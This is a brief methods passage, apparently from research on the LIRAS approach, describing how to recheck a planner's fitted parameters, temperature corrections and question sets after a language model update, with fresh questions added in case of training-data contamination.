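After any update, the researcher should rerun the original questions with the same prompt and settings, refit the planner, and check whether the parameters have changed by more than their intervals allow. The researcher also needs some new questions, in case the old ones have entered the training data. Any correction should be rechecked too, because a k of 0.5 that fixed a model with twice the true β would make its successor too noisy if the successor already had the right β. With LIRAS, the planner stays the same when the language model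 changes, so the researcher can give both releases the same descriptions and compare the goals, costs and temperatures they write.
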